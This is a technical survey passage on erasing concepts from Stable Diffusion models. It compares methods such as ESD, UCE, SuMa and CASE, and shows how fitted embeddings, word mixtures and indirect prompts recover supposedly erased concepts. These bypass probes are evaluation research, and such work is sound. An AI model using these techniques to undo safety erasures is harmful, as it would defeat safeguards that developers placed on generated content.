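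Negative weights would also make the choice of words nearly arbitrary. A token embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so any 768 linearly independent embeddings can produce every possible vector if some weights may be negative. An analyst could write "church" exactly as a combination of 768 words that have nothing to do with churches. If no weight is negative, the words can't cancel each other out, and adding an unrelated word usually makes the mixture a worse match.

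### Which network the words describe

SpLiCE works on CLIP alone, so its words for a picture of a church would be the same before and after any edit to the U-Net, as CURE's subspaces would be. Conceptor uses the U-Net's error to set the weights in its mixture of words, so the mixture can change when the U-Net does.

In an ablation on 28 professions, Chefer and colleagues replaced the fitted words with the 50 words that CLIP rated most similar to the pictures. This lowered the similarity between the new pictures and the originals from 87.0 to 80.1 and worsened the FID for each concept from 108 to 131. *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, which describes PARSE, reached a compatible conclusion by measuring how each word changes the noise estimate. Related words changed it in similar ways, while randomly chosen words didn't, and the paper found this a more reliable guide to relevant words than CLIP similarity.

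CLIP still influences the result, because Chefer and colleagues first reduce the vocabulary to the entries that CLIP rates closest to the pictures, and every mixture passes through CLIP's text encoder before reaching the U-Net. The fit therefore describes CLIP and the U-Net together. Most erasure methods leave the text encoder unchanged, though, and in those cases any difference between the words for "church" in the original and edited models must come from the U-Net or from chance variation in the search.

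### What erased models still connect to a concept

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SAFER, applied the idea to erased models in *The Dual Power of Interpretable Token Embeddings*, and extended the study in a revision of October 2026. They fitted non-negative mixtures of words to copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that existing methods had edited to forget a concept, then listed the words with the largest weights in each mixture. Their main comparison covers ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not (FMN) and SPM. FMN fine-tunes the U-Net, and SPM adds a small adapter.

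After ESD erased "garbage truck", the model drew one for only 4% of the prompts that asked for it by name. The words with the largest weights in the fitted mixtures included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". After ESD or UCE erased "church", the top words included "abbey", "mary" and "kirk", a Scottish word for a church. In the FMN and SPM models, "church" itself was still prominent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger erasure removes the obvious words and leaves indirect associations. The church results fit this, since ESD and UCE suppressed churches much more than FMN and SPM did. But this compares different methods rather than different strengths of one method, so the idea that obvious words go first is an inference. The Van Gogh results fit less well. Words such as "vincent" and "gogh" turned up to some degree in all four models, including the ESD model, which rarely produced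 his style when a prompt named him. The words "monet", "munch" (for Edvard Munch) and "oats" appeared alongside them.

The word "gogh" can contribute to a mixture even when the name no longer works in a prompt. UCE, for example, redirects only the embeddings on its list, and a mixture in which "gogh" is one of hundreds of words produces a different embedding.

The researchers also used CLIP to score how similar the recovered mixtures are to the original concept, with 1 meaning identical. The table lists these scores beside the share of images in which a classifier still found the concept when the prompt named it. For Van Gogh, an image counted if his style was among the classifier's top three guesses.

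| Model edited with | Church, when named | Similarity to "church" | Van Gogh, when named | Similarity to "Van Gogh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 9% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.61 |
| UCE | 7% | 0.79 | 71% | 0.74 |
| SPM | 44% | 0.82 | 44% | 0.67 |
| FMN | 52% | 0.85 | 22% | 0.61 |

Within each concept, the models that still draw it tend to have higher similarity scores, although there are only four models. The scores can't be compared between concepts. The ESD model's score for church is slightly higher than the UCE model's score for Van Gogh, yet the ESD model draws a church in 9% of images and the UCE model draws Van Gogh's style in 71%. A score of 0.61 also doesn't mean that 61% of the concept remains, because the scale doesn't start at zero. Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP gives positive similarities even to pairs of arbitrary captions.

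Ordinary prompts give similar evidence without any fitting. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) found that a model with "horse" erased may still draw a horse for "a jockey at the racetrack". They attribute this to how the model learned the concept, since words such as "jockey" and "saddle" also activate it. They also found that related concepts can overlap in the image network without overlapping in the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion XL, the CLIP text embeddings of nine out of ten concepts overlapped with those of related concepts. In FLUX, which uses the T5 encoder, they measured no such overlap for any of five concepts, yet erasing a concept still damaged related concepts more than others.

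### Leftover or neighbour?

Recovering a word like "abbey" after erasing "church" doesn't necessarily mean the erasure failed. An abbey often has a church in it, but a developer who erases "church" with a good retain set would want to keep "abbey". Similarly, someone erasing garbage trucks would expect the model to still draw dumpsters, bins and landfills. The recovered words may show that the edit left part of the concept in place, or that it preserved related concepts as intended, and a list of words isn't enough to tell which.

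Wang and colleagues measured how removing the indirect routes as well affects neighbouring concepts. Averaged over five concepts, the target reappeared for only 3.5% of indirect prompts with an aggressive method called STEREO, but the score for preserving neighbouring concepts was 18.0. With another method, SEOT, the target reappeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts, and the preservation score was 85.1.

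### Where the links came from

Chen and colleagues argue that the edited models inherited these links from the original. They tested this by putting the vectors they had fitted to the erased models into the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. It drew a church for 84–93% of the prompts, depending on which erased model the vectors came from, and Van Gogh's style for 84–93% as well. If the edit had created a new, accidental code for churches, there would be no reason to expect the original model to draw a church from it.

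Vectors fitted to the model erased with ESD produced churches in the one erased with UCE for 84% of prompts, but vectors fitted to the UCE model worked in the ESD model for only 42%. ESD seems to have cut some links that UCE left in place.

The success rates exaggerate the advantage of fitted vectors over plain prompts, because the vectors got more tries. The ESD model drew a church for 91% of prompts with fitted vectors, compared with 9% when the prompt used the word. But Chen and colleagues fitted five vectors for each concept, generated an image with each, and counted a success if any of the five images showed the concept, while the plain prompt got only one image. With five independent tries at 9%, the plain prompt would succeed nearly 40% of the time, which is still far below 91%. In a smaller test on another ESD model, a single fitted vector succeeded 62% of the time, against 15% for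 the plain prompt.

The transfer test shows inheritance only in the sense that the original model already drew churches from these vectors. It doesn't show that the model stored "church" as a mixture of "abbey", "mary" and "kirk". A mixture of words can lead the model to draw a church without matching how the model represents one.

### Projecting the recovered directions out

The analysis also suggests a repair. If the fitted vectors span the directions through which the concept remains reachable, developers can remove those directions from the vocabulary. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the recovered directions. Chen and colleagues replace each token embedding $v_i$ with

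$$v_i'=v_i-UU^Tv_i$$

Unlike CURE's operator, this is a true projection, and it changes the vocabulary table that feeds the text encoder, not the U-Net.

After removing 100 directions, the researchers reran the search from scratch on the repaired models. The table gives the share of prompts for which the search found a way to make the model draw the concept.

| Model edited with | Church, before repair | Church, after | Van Gogh, before repair | Van Gogh, after |
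|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91% | 40% | 81% | 17% |
| UCE | 83% | 3% | 94% | 14% |
| SPM | 85% | 24% | 83% | 12% |
| FMN | 83% | 14% | 96% | 23% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of the starting rates. Its main results give 98% for both church with FMN and Van Gogh with UCE. The drop is large either way, but none of the rates falls to zero. Chen and colleagues give several possible reasons. The first search may have missed some directions, part of what remains may not be linear, and the classifiers that judge the images make mistakes.

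After the repair for Van Gogh, the UCE model could still draw blue butterflies and bright stars, even though "blue" and "star" are closely related to the directions removed. This may be because an embedding with a cosine of 0.3 to a removed direction keeps 95% of its length. The researchers show only a few such images.

Removing more directions still does more damage. On one ESD model, the CLIP score between images and everyday captions was 30.1 before the repair, 29.6 with 100 directions removed, 28.5 with 200 and 24.7 with 350. An average over everyday captions can also miss damage to concepts close to the target. Removing 20 directions to repair the ESD model for Van Gogh reduced the match between prompts and images by 0.80 for Van Gogh, but also by 0.49 for Monet and 0.44 for Picasso, while increasing it by 0.42 for Cézanne. Each figure comes from 60 images, so the differences between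 painters may be partly noise.

The repair works much less well when the fitted embedding can be any vector. On the same ESD model used for the caption scores, removing 100 directions barely lowered the embedding's success rate. Getting the rate below 10% required removing 390 of the 768 dimensions, which left the model following ordinary prompts badly. So the mixtures of words covered only some of the inputs that lead to the concept.

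### How much the top words explain

Even with non-negative weights, the same vector can have several descriptions. Suppose that "abbey" is at (1, 0), "steeple" at (0, 1) and "chapel" at (1, 1), and that the model draws a church from the vector (2, 1). Then

$$(2,1)=2\,(1,0)+(0,1)=(1,0)+(1,1)$$

Suppose the same vector can be described as two parts "abbey" and one part "steeple", or as equal parts "abbey" and "chapel". Both descriptions produce the same picture, but only the first would lead a reader to conclude that steeples matter. The real vocabulary has many times more vectors than dimensions, so it allows far more alternative descriptions.

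Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations give the same vector, and say that the small network and the penalty make the search settle on similar ones. They repeated the fit with new pictures and new random starts. On average, 8.0 of the top ten words and 29.0 of all fifty matched for concrete concepts, compared with 7.2 and 25.7 for abstract ones. This repeatability is good, but it comes partly from the rule for choosing among mixtures. A rule that always picked the alphabetically first solution would also be perfectly repeatable, even though we could learn nothing about the model from its words.

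Results for erased models are less repeatable. Chen and colleagues built subspaces of 100 directions from 18 runs on one ESD model and measured the overlap between pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces. Unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap by 100/768, or 0.13. Runs on different pictures overlapped by 0.31, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Runs on the same pictures with different random starts overlapped by 0.32, so most of the disagreement comes from the search itself. The researchers describe what they recover as "not a unique or complete representation of the concept". So when two edited models give different word lists, some of the difference may also appear between two fits of the same model.

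The weights are also spread over many more words than a word cloud can show. In Conceptor, the 50 listed words make up the whole vector, so its FID of 9.8 evaluates exactly those words. Chen and colleagues dropped the penalty that enforces this, because erased models connect the concept to a wider set of words, so their top 50 words are only part of the mixture. For the first vector fitted to the ESD model, it takes 547 words to account for 90% of the total squared weight for "church", and 668 for "Van Gogh".

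Squaring the weights probably understates the importance of the small ones. If 50 words have a weight of 0.1 each and another 500 have a weight of 0.032 each, each group holds about half of the squared weight. But if all the words share a direction, such as something religious, the first group contributes 50 × 0.1 = 5 units along it and the second contributes 500 × 0.032 = 16. No weight is negative, so these contributions don't cancel. The words whose weights are too small to appear in the cloud could therefore supply most of what makes the model draw the concept.

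An experiment on one mixture supports this. Chen and colleagues kept the words with the largest weights and set the other weights to zero. A few dozen words didn't bring the concept back, but it returned gradually as the number rose towards 1,500.

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018) handled this problem for image classifiers. Each explanation gives the contribution of every concept and the "uninterpreted residual", the part that none of them explains. The equivalent for a word cloud would be a figure for how often the listed words alone make the model draw a church.

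The words with the largest weights are related to the concept partly because Chen and colleagues restrict the search to words that CLIP already rates as close to the target. Finding "landfill" in a mixture for "garbage truck" is therefore not surprising, and the fit adds only the ranking within that shortlist. A word's effect can also depend on the words around it. Chefer and colleagues found that "link" on its own makes the model draw Link, the video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides of the picture.

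The word lists are most useful as leads. Someone who sees "kirk" in the list for a model with churches erased can put "kirk" in an ordinary prompt and check whether a church appears. That test doesn't depend on the mixture being unique.

### What a search can and can't establish

A successful fit shows that some input built from the vocabulary still makes the model draw the concept, so the edit can't have removed the ability entirely. It doesn't show that the model has a separate, intact representation of the concept. Textual inversion can make a model draw a user's own toy, which the model had no word for. Similarly, a search might assemble a garbage truck from a truck, a bin and a landfill, all of which the edit was supposed to keep. To test whether the search found a remaining concept or assembled it from others, researchers could run the same search on a model trained without any pictures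 of garbage trucks.

An unsuccessful fit shows less than a successful one. The search made the repaired UCE model draw a church for only 3% of prompts, even though Stable Diffusion 1.4 had learned about churches and the repair didn't change the U-Net. Before the vocabulary changed, the same U-Net had drawn churches for 83% of prompts under the same kind of search. An auditor who didn't know this history might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned about churches.

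The search can also fail when there is something to find. On one ESD model, it succeeded 98% of the time with the shortlist of related words and 28% of the time with the whole vocabulary. Every mixture of words from the shortlist is also a mixture of words from the whole vocabulary, so the larger search missed solutions that were available to it.

The search made the model draw a tench, a fish, for 27% of prompts after erasure with ESD, 80% after FMN and 84% after SPM. ESD's lower figure is hard to interpret, because ESD may have removed more of the concept or may have left it in a form that mixtures of words don't reach. *TINA+* (2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. It used a probe that takes no text and reports that in ESD models with tench, church, parachute or garbage truck erased, the U-Net's activations still formed a distinct cluster for each concept.

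## How many directions a concept takes up

Researchers searched one edited model 18 times for the same concept, and the word mixtures they found spanned mostly different subspaces. CURE and SAFER, however, assume that each concept has its own subspace, which a method can find and remove. Whether that is true depends on what we require of the subspace, and we can test three requirements.

A concept's subspace is repeatable if different prompts about the concept lead to the same one. It is method-independent if different ways of computing it agree. It is sufficient if removing it removes the concept. A subspace can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a formula that returned the same three directions for every concept would be repeatable. Removing all 768 dimensions of the text embeddings would remove every concept along with every other ability, so sufficiency is informative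 only if the subspace is small and the model still works without it.

### Comparing two subspaces

Two subspaces almost never match exactly, so researchers measure how close they are with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between vectors that are perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspace. There are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U_A^TU_B$, so one SVD gives all of them.

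Suppose one list of church prompts has the embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and another has (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 2). Each list spans a plane. Both planes contain the line through (2, 1, 0), so the first principal angle between them is 0°, but the second is 77°. Two planes in three dimensions always share a line, so the first angle isn't evidence that the lists agree. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated subspaces of a few directions are nearly perpendicular, so a small angle is much stronger evidence of agreement.

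Park and colleagues used principal angles to test repeatability, and found that short lists of phrases gave noticeably different subspaces, while longer lists gave closer ones. Comparing whole subspaces is safer than comparing individual singular directions, which can change a lot after a small change to the prompts. Suppose two prompts have the embeddings (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2.9, 0). Their singular values are 3 and 2.9, and the strongest direction is the first axis. Adding a third prompt at (1, 1, 0) turns the strongest direction by 37°. If the second prompt had been at (0, 1, 0), with a singular value of 1, the same addition would have turned it by only 7°. In both cases the prompts span the same plane before and after the addition. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the turn in general by the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the directions' strengths.

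A method that keeps only some of the directions is therefore well justified if there is a large gap just after the last one it keeps. SAFER can work with one direction per painting because of the gap that Chen and colleagues found after the first direction. A cut-off based on total strength ignores the gaps. For example, the two original church prompts put 90% of their energy in one direction, so a 90% cut-off keeps one direction and a 95% cut-off keeps two.

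Subtracting the average embedding before the SVD can matter even more. Without subtraction, the strongest direction of the two church prompts is (1, 1, 0), which they share. Subtracting their average leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), whose only direction is (1, −1, 0), perpendicular to the first. SAFER's derivation assumes that the average is zero, while Das Biswas and colleagues decompose CURE's embeddings without subtracting the average.

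### Two directions or three

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that a single direction carries a style. Besides removing the Van Gogh direction $u$, they amplified it by replacing each embedding $e$ with $(I+\lambda u u^T)e$. They used two prompts that named no artist, one for a sunflower and one for a village. As $\lambda$ rose, the pictures gradually took on swirling brushstrokes and bold colour contrasts. For this to work, the embeddings of these prompts must already have had some component along $u$, so removing $u$ would change them too. But Chen and colleagues didn't consider one direction sufficient for removal, because Van Gogh's paintings vary too much in style.

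Nguyen, Tran and Pham (*SuMa*, 2025) tried to count how many directions are enough. They started with Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method that redirects a specific concept to a more general one, such as "grumpy cat" to "cat". For each of five concepts, they fitted an embedding to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and saved snapshots from the later part of the fit. Every snapshot made the model draw the concept. When they erased one snapshot, the others stopped working too. The cosines between the erased snapshot and the others ranged from 0.6 to 1.

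Nguyen and colleagues next fitted a new embedding to the edited model. It made the model draw the concept again, though its cosine with the old snapshots was only 0.3 to 0.4. They concluded that a concept is a subspace rather than a single vector, and that erasing a subspace also erases any embedding whose cosine with it is above 0.6.

To test this, they alternated between fitting and erasing, and collected one embedding per round. For each new embedding $x$ they measured its cosine with the span of the earlier ones, which form the columns of a matrix $S$:

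$$c=\cos(x,Px)=\frac{\|Px\|}{\|x\|},\qquad P=S(S^TS)^{-1}S^T$$

$P$ is the projection onto the span, and the inverse in the middle allows for columns that aren't perpendicular. The church prompt at (3, 1, 2) has a cosine of 0.76 with the line along (1, 1, 0) and 0.85 with the plane of the first two coordinates. Adding a direction to a span never lowers the cosine.

With three or more collected embeddings, the average cosine similarity rose above 0.6. The researchers then erased either the first two embeddings or the first three, using the second stage of STEREO, which erases a whole set at once. A newly fitted embedding still brought the concept back in 85.32% of tests after they erased two, but in 3.21% after they erased three. A different probe, which could only combine existing vocabulary entries, succeeded in 1.52% of tests on the model with three erased.

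### How much the 0.6 threshold can support

The drop from 85% to 3% is striking, but the threshold proposed to explain it is based on five concepts, one model and one erasure method. Nguyen and colleagues saw embeddings at 0.6 and above stop working and an embedding at 0.3 to 0.4 work. They report no results in between, so the data fit a threshold of 0.45 as well as one of 0.6.

An embedding with a cosine of 0.6 lies mostly outside the subspace. Only 36% of its squared length is in the span, and projecting the span out would leave 80% of its length. The geometry alone therefore can't explain why erasing three embeddings stops the fourth. Fine-tuning on three embeddings presumably also changes the model's response to others near them. Projection doesn't have this side effect, which may be why the repair of the vocabulary table had to remove 390 of the 768 dimensions from an ESD model before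 arbitrary fitted embeddings mostly failed. The figures of 3 and 390 come from different operations on different edited models.

The cosines suggest that the search eventually runs out of new directions. If every pair of collected embeddings had a cosine between 0.3 and 0.4, the fourth could have a cosine of at most 0.55 with the span of the first three. The measured average was above 0.6, so later embeddings must overlap more with earlier ones than the second did with the first. The number of rounds this takes seems to differ between concepts. In pictures that the original model generated from each round's embedding, Van Gogh's style and golf balls seemed to be gone by the fifth round, while garbage trucks and English springers were still recognisable. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* allows for this difference in its PARSE method, which widens its subspace for at most five rounds and stops early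 when its search no longer brings the concept back strongly enough.

A test in the supplement to *SuMa* complicates the threshold. Erasing one of the three collected embeddings left the other two working. The researchers then looked for a new embedding whose keys and values were as close as possible to those of all three. Its cosine with each was above 0.6, and erasing it erased all three, consistent with the threshold. But the edited model was no better protected against newly fitted embeddings. Erasing a direction close to every known embedding of a concept may therefore not remove the concept. It isn't surprising that one direction can be close to all three, because the average of three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.35 has a cosine of 0.75 with each of them.

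General damage to the model may also partly explain the 3.21%. In the paper's later comparison, STEREO raised the FID on object classes from 17.0 to about 27, so the pictures were noticeably worse. Nguyen and colleagues designed their own method, SuMa, to avoid this loss of quality.

### Mapping the subspace to a neighbour

STEREO pushes the collected embeddings away from what they used to produce without giving them a target, while SuMa moves them toward one. In each round, SuMa saves two embeddings from the same fit, the final one $u_j$ and an early snapshot $v_j$ to use as the target. The snapshot usually produces something more general, such as an ordinary cat instead of Grumpy Cat. It is also closer to the final embedding than the word for the general category is. For garbage trucks, the snapshot was 1.05 away and the category word 1.28. For English springers, the distances were 0.72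 and 0.96. A shorter distance should mean a smaller change to the weights.

The method puts both sets of embeddings into prompts, runs these through the text encoder and multiplies the results by the key and value matrices of each layer. This gives a target subspace and a reference subspace for every layer. It then fine-tunes each matrix $W$ to reduce

$$\sum_j\big\|Wu_j-P_VWu_j\big\|^2+\sum_j\big\|Wv_j-P_VWv_j\big\|^2$$

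where $P_V$ is the projection onto that layer's reference subspace, and $u_j$ and $v_j$ now stand for the text encoder's outputs. The first sum moves the target's keys and values into the reference subspace, and the second keeps the reference's own keys and values there. The formula doesn't specify where in the subspace they should land. SuMa adds the Concept Ablation loss, which trains the model's whole noise estimate for the target to match its estimate for the general term.

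The reference should be near the target, but not too near. For object classes, newly fitted embeddings brought the concept back in 12% of images when the reference was the chosen snapshot, 56% when it was a later snapshot closer to the target, and 18% when it was the name of the general category.

The paper also tests the mapping without the Concept Ablation loss. This is the closest it comes to testing whether the subspace alone is sufficient. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier found the concept when the prompt contained an embedding fitted to that model.

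| Concept | Original model | Concept Ablation alone | Mapping alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 74% | 69% | 29% | 3% |
| English springer | 86% | 87% | 37% | 12% |
| Van Gogh's style | 86% | 79% | 76% | 5% |

Moving the three-direction subspace achieved much of the intended effect for objects but very little for Van Gogh's style. The combination worked for all of them, with an FID of 18.3 for object classes and 17.2 for the style. After the full edit, prompts for a garbage truck produced a semi-trailer truck.

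### Subspaces built from activations

All the subspaces so far are built from the text vectors that the image network takes as input. Moon and colleagues' method, Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), instead uses what the network computes from those vectors. The first version of their paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, called the method PURE.

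To compare the two kinds of subspace, they computed both for each concept from the same six short prompts, such as "painting by" and "style of" followed by the artist's name. The text basis came from an SVD of the prompts' embeddings. For the activation basis, they ran each prompt from ten random starts for ten denoising steps and averaged each layer's cross-attention output over the image, which gave 600 vectors per layer for the SVD. For both bases, they kept the leading directions that together accounted for 95% of the variance.

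They then trained a simple classifier in each basis to separate the concept from nine others of the same kind, and tested it on prompts with more varied wording. The classifier recognised the concept in 12% of the new prompts with the text basis and in 66% with the activation basis. For styles alone, the figures were 11% and 59%. An activation basis built from only six vectors still reached 64%, so the number of vectors doesn't explain the difference. Six vectors span at most six directions, so six or fewer directions per layer can carry most of what the classifier uses.

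The network's activations contain no information about the text that the text embeddings lack. Each activation is a mixture of the prompt's 77 value vectors, which depend only on the text. The partly denoised image affects only the proportions of the mixture. The gain must therefore come from the proportions, which favor the words that matter for the image, and from the value matrix, which can map differently worded prompts to similar values.

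The experiment has two weaknesses. Moon and colleagues report only recall, the share of relevant prompts that the classifier caught. A classifier that accepted every prompt would score 100%, so we can't tell how specific the activation basis is without a false alarm rate. As described, the control with six vectors rebuilt only the basis, so the classifier may still have trained on more examples than its text counterpart.

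### The edit and what it leaves

Let $P_F$ and $P_R$ be the projections onto a layer's forget and retain subspaces. CASE looks for the operator closest to $I-P_F$ that leaves every vector in the retain subspace unchanged. The answer is to apply the identity to the part of a vector inside the retain subspace and $I-P_F$ to the rest:

$$E=P_R+(I-P_F)(I-P_R)=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

CASE's new weights are $EW_K$ and $EW_V$, where $E$ is a true projection applied on the output side and computed separately for each of the 16 cross-attention layers. Its guarantee for the retain subspace is exact. CURE's operator has the same form, but it shrinks the text directions by varying amounts and multiplies the matrices on the input side.

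The same guarantee limits the erasure, and principal angles measure by how much. If a direction in the forget subspace makes a principal angle $\theta$ with the retain subspace, $E$ multiplies it by $\cos^2\theta$. Only directions perpendicular to the retain subspace disappear. Suppose the forget direction is (1, 1, 0). If the retain subspace is the line through the barn at (1, 0, 4), the angle is 80° and 3% of the direction remains. If it is the line through the castle at (2, 2, 1), the angle is 19° and 89% remains.

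If the mixing proportions stay the same, multiplying the value matrix by $E$ has the same effect as applying $E$ to the activation. This justification doesn't extend to the key matrix, because keys and values belong to different spaces, even though their vectors have the same length. CASE edits both matrices, and the paper's ablations don't include a version that edits only the values.

CASE still did well in tests. Moon and colleagues used 10,000 varied prompts per concept on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For well-known characters such as Pikachu, the edit reduced the share of images showing the target from 86% to 8%, while the share in which other characters were recognisable fell from 66% to 60%. Styles were harder to remove, with the target still appearing in 21% of images, down from 66%.

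### Why the retest of CURE came out differently

In the same tests, CURE left the erased styles detectable in 42.7% of images, against 65.5% for the unedited model. Das Biswas and colleagues had reported much stronger erasure. The two papers overlap on Van Gogh:

| Model | Van Gogh detected, CURE paper | Van Gogh detected, retest | Other artists detected, CURE paper | Other artists detected, retest |
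|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 68% | 95% | 63% |
| CURE | 30% | 46% | 94% | 59% |
| UCE | 95% | 24% | 98% | 10% |
| CASE | not tested | 12% | not tested | 58% |

Some of the gap comes from the prompts. The CURE paper used 20 per artist, and the retest used 10,000 with more varied wording. A subspace built from a few phrasings of the artist's name is more likely to miss some prompts in the larger set.

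The two tests also used different judges. In the CURE paper, GPT-4o classified each picture's style. In the retest, a smaller vision-language model, InternVL2.5, answered a yes-or-no question about one artist. Even the original model scores 27 points lower in the retest, so neither column measures the edit alone. Dividing by the original model's score helps a little. By that measure, about a third of Van Gogh's style survived CURE in its own paper and about two thirds in the retest.

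The list of protected concepts may matter most. CURE's object tests protected no concepts, whereas the retest's set-up includes 54 prompts about nine other artists, among them Monet and Cézanne. If the CURE runs used that list, CURE's formula would have restored whatever Van Gogh's embeddings share with theirs. Moon and colleagues saw this effect when they enlarged the protected list for Pikachu. With no protected concepts, the text and activation bases both removed the character almost completely and badly damaged others. As the list grew, Pikachu reappeared quickly with the text basis and more slowly with the activation basis.

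The two papers report opposite results for UCE. In one, it barely removed Van Gogh's style. In the other, it removed more of his style than CURE did, along with the styles of most of the other artists. The settings must have differed a great deal, so neither paper's ranking is strong evidence of how the methods compare in general.

### What the subspace depends on

The number of directions each of these papers reports for a concept depends on more than the concept itself. For example, the methods compute their subspaces in different places.

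| Method | Vectors that define the subspace | Where it lies | Directions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Text embeddings of prompts | Text-embedding space, shared by all layers | All, with different weights |
| SAFER | Text embeddings of prompts with a fitted word | Text-embedding space, shared by all layers | One per painting |
| OCE | Text embeddings after the key matrix | Key space of each layer | All, without ranking |
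| SuMa | Fitted embeddings after the key or value matrix | Key or value space of each layer | Three |
| CASE | Cross-attention activations | Activation space of each layer | Enough for 95% of the variance |

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* builds OCE's subspaces with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes vectors perpendicular but doesn't order them by importance, so a minor direction counts as much as the main one. To test whether different methods find the same subspace, researchers could map a text subspace through a layer's value matrix and measure its principal angles with CASE's subspace for that layer. Moon and colleagues compared their text and activation bases by recall, not by angle. Recall differed even with the same prompts, which shows that the two bases aren't interchangeable.

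In CASE, the choice of prompts matters less with activations than with text embeddings, but still matters. Replacing the six template prompts for Pikachu with natural ones improved the erasure for both bases. Adding more natural prompts strengthened the text-based edit but also did more damage to other characters. The activation-based edit was already strong with a few natural prompts.

The denoising steps matter more. When Moon and colleagues collected activations from a single step instead of ten, the target appeared in 74% of images, close to the rate for the unedited model. With the default ten steps, it appeared in 14%. A single step starts from pure noise, before any of the image has formed. Using one random start instead of ten strengthened erasure, with the target appearing in 9% of images, but lowered recognition of related concepts from 61% to 53%, probably because the subspace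 included features of one particular picture.

The layer matters because each layer has its own activations, and subspaces from layers of different widths can't be compared by angle. HOSE, by Wei and colleagues, also allows for differences between layers by limiting its edits more strictly in some than in others.

The variance cut-off had a large effect on newer models. On Stable Diffusion XL, raising it strengthened the activation-based edit, whereas the text-based edit barely reduced how often the target appeared over much of the range of cut-offs. A higher cut-off adds weaker directions, which are more likely to belong to other concepts too. Erasing many concepts at once also harms other concepts. With no protected artists, CASE's average CLIP score for artists it wasn't meant to erase fell from 25.1 after erasing one style to 19.6 after erasing 100.

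## Testing whether the concept is still in the model

An edited model that no longer draws churches may have lost the ability, or the edit may only stop ordinary prompts from reaching it. Word mixtures and repeated erasure both point towards the second possibility, but each is only one kind of test. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran several kinds of test on the same edited models. They call the first possibility destruction-based removal, in which the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely however the model arrives at them. They call the second guidance-based avoidance, in which the edit steers the model away from the concept but leaves its knowledge of the concept in place.

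Stable Diffusion draws something coherent even for a nonsense prompt such as "asdf hjasfk", so a coherent picture with no dog in it doesn't show that the model has lost the concept of dogs. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) frames the same problem in terms of reversibility, arguing that if an edit had really removed a concept, minor changes to the model shouldn't bring it back.

### Two ways to stop a picture

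Bayes' rule makes the distinction more exact. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)$$

Up to scaling, a diffusion model's noise estimate is the negative of such a gradient. The estimate for the empty prompt corresponds to the first term on the right, which covers how likely a picture is with no prompt. The difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies corresponds to the second term, which covers how well the picture fits the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term and destruction changes the first. ESD and UCE are designed for avoidance, because neither formula requires the model to make churches less likely when there is no prompt.

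Destructive and avoiding edits can have nearly the same effect on what a model draws when prompted with the erased concept. Suppose that a model with no prompt draws a church 1% of the time and a town hall 1% of the time, and that the prompt "church" multiplies the relative likelihood of churches by 1,000 and of town halls by 50. The relative likelihoods are then 10 for churches, 0.5 for town halls and 0.98 for everything else, so the model draws a church 87% of the time. A destructive edit sets the 1% for churches to zero. An avoiding edit keeps the 1% but cuts the factor of 1,000 to 1. After either edit, the prompt "church" produces a town hall about a third of the time and a church less than 1% of the time. With no prompt, only the model with the avoiding edit still draws churches.

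### What seven edits left behind

Lu and colleagues tested seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. The methods were UCE, RECE, the two versions of ESD, STEREO, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent trains the model to draw the concept less well. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

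Some probes searched for an input that would make the edited model draw the concept, either a fitted embedding or an unusual prompt. Others gave the model visual context, such as a partly masked picture or one that the original model had started and the edited model had to finish. A third kind added extra random noise during generation and kept the result that CLIP rated closest to the concept. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

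| Edit | Prompt names the concept | Fitted embedding | Original model drew the first fifth of the steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
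| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the concept, but they differ on the other probes. UCE and both versions of ESD seem to avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. RECE resisted the search for unusual prompts (7.2%) but not fitted embeddings, so whether it looks robust depends on the test. Results for task vectors and STEREO are mixed. The task-vector model could still fill in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and the concept reappeared far more often in the STEREO model when the original model had done the early steps.

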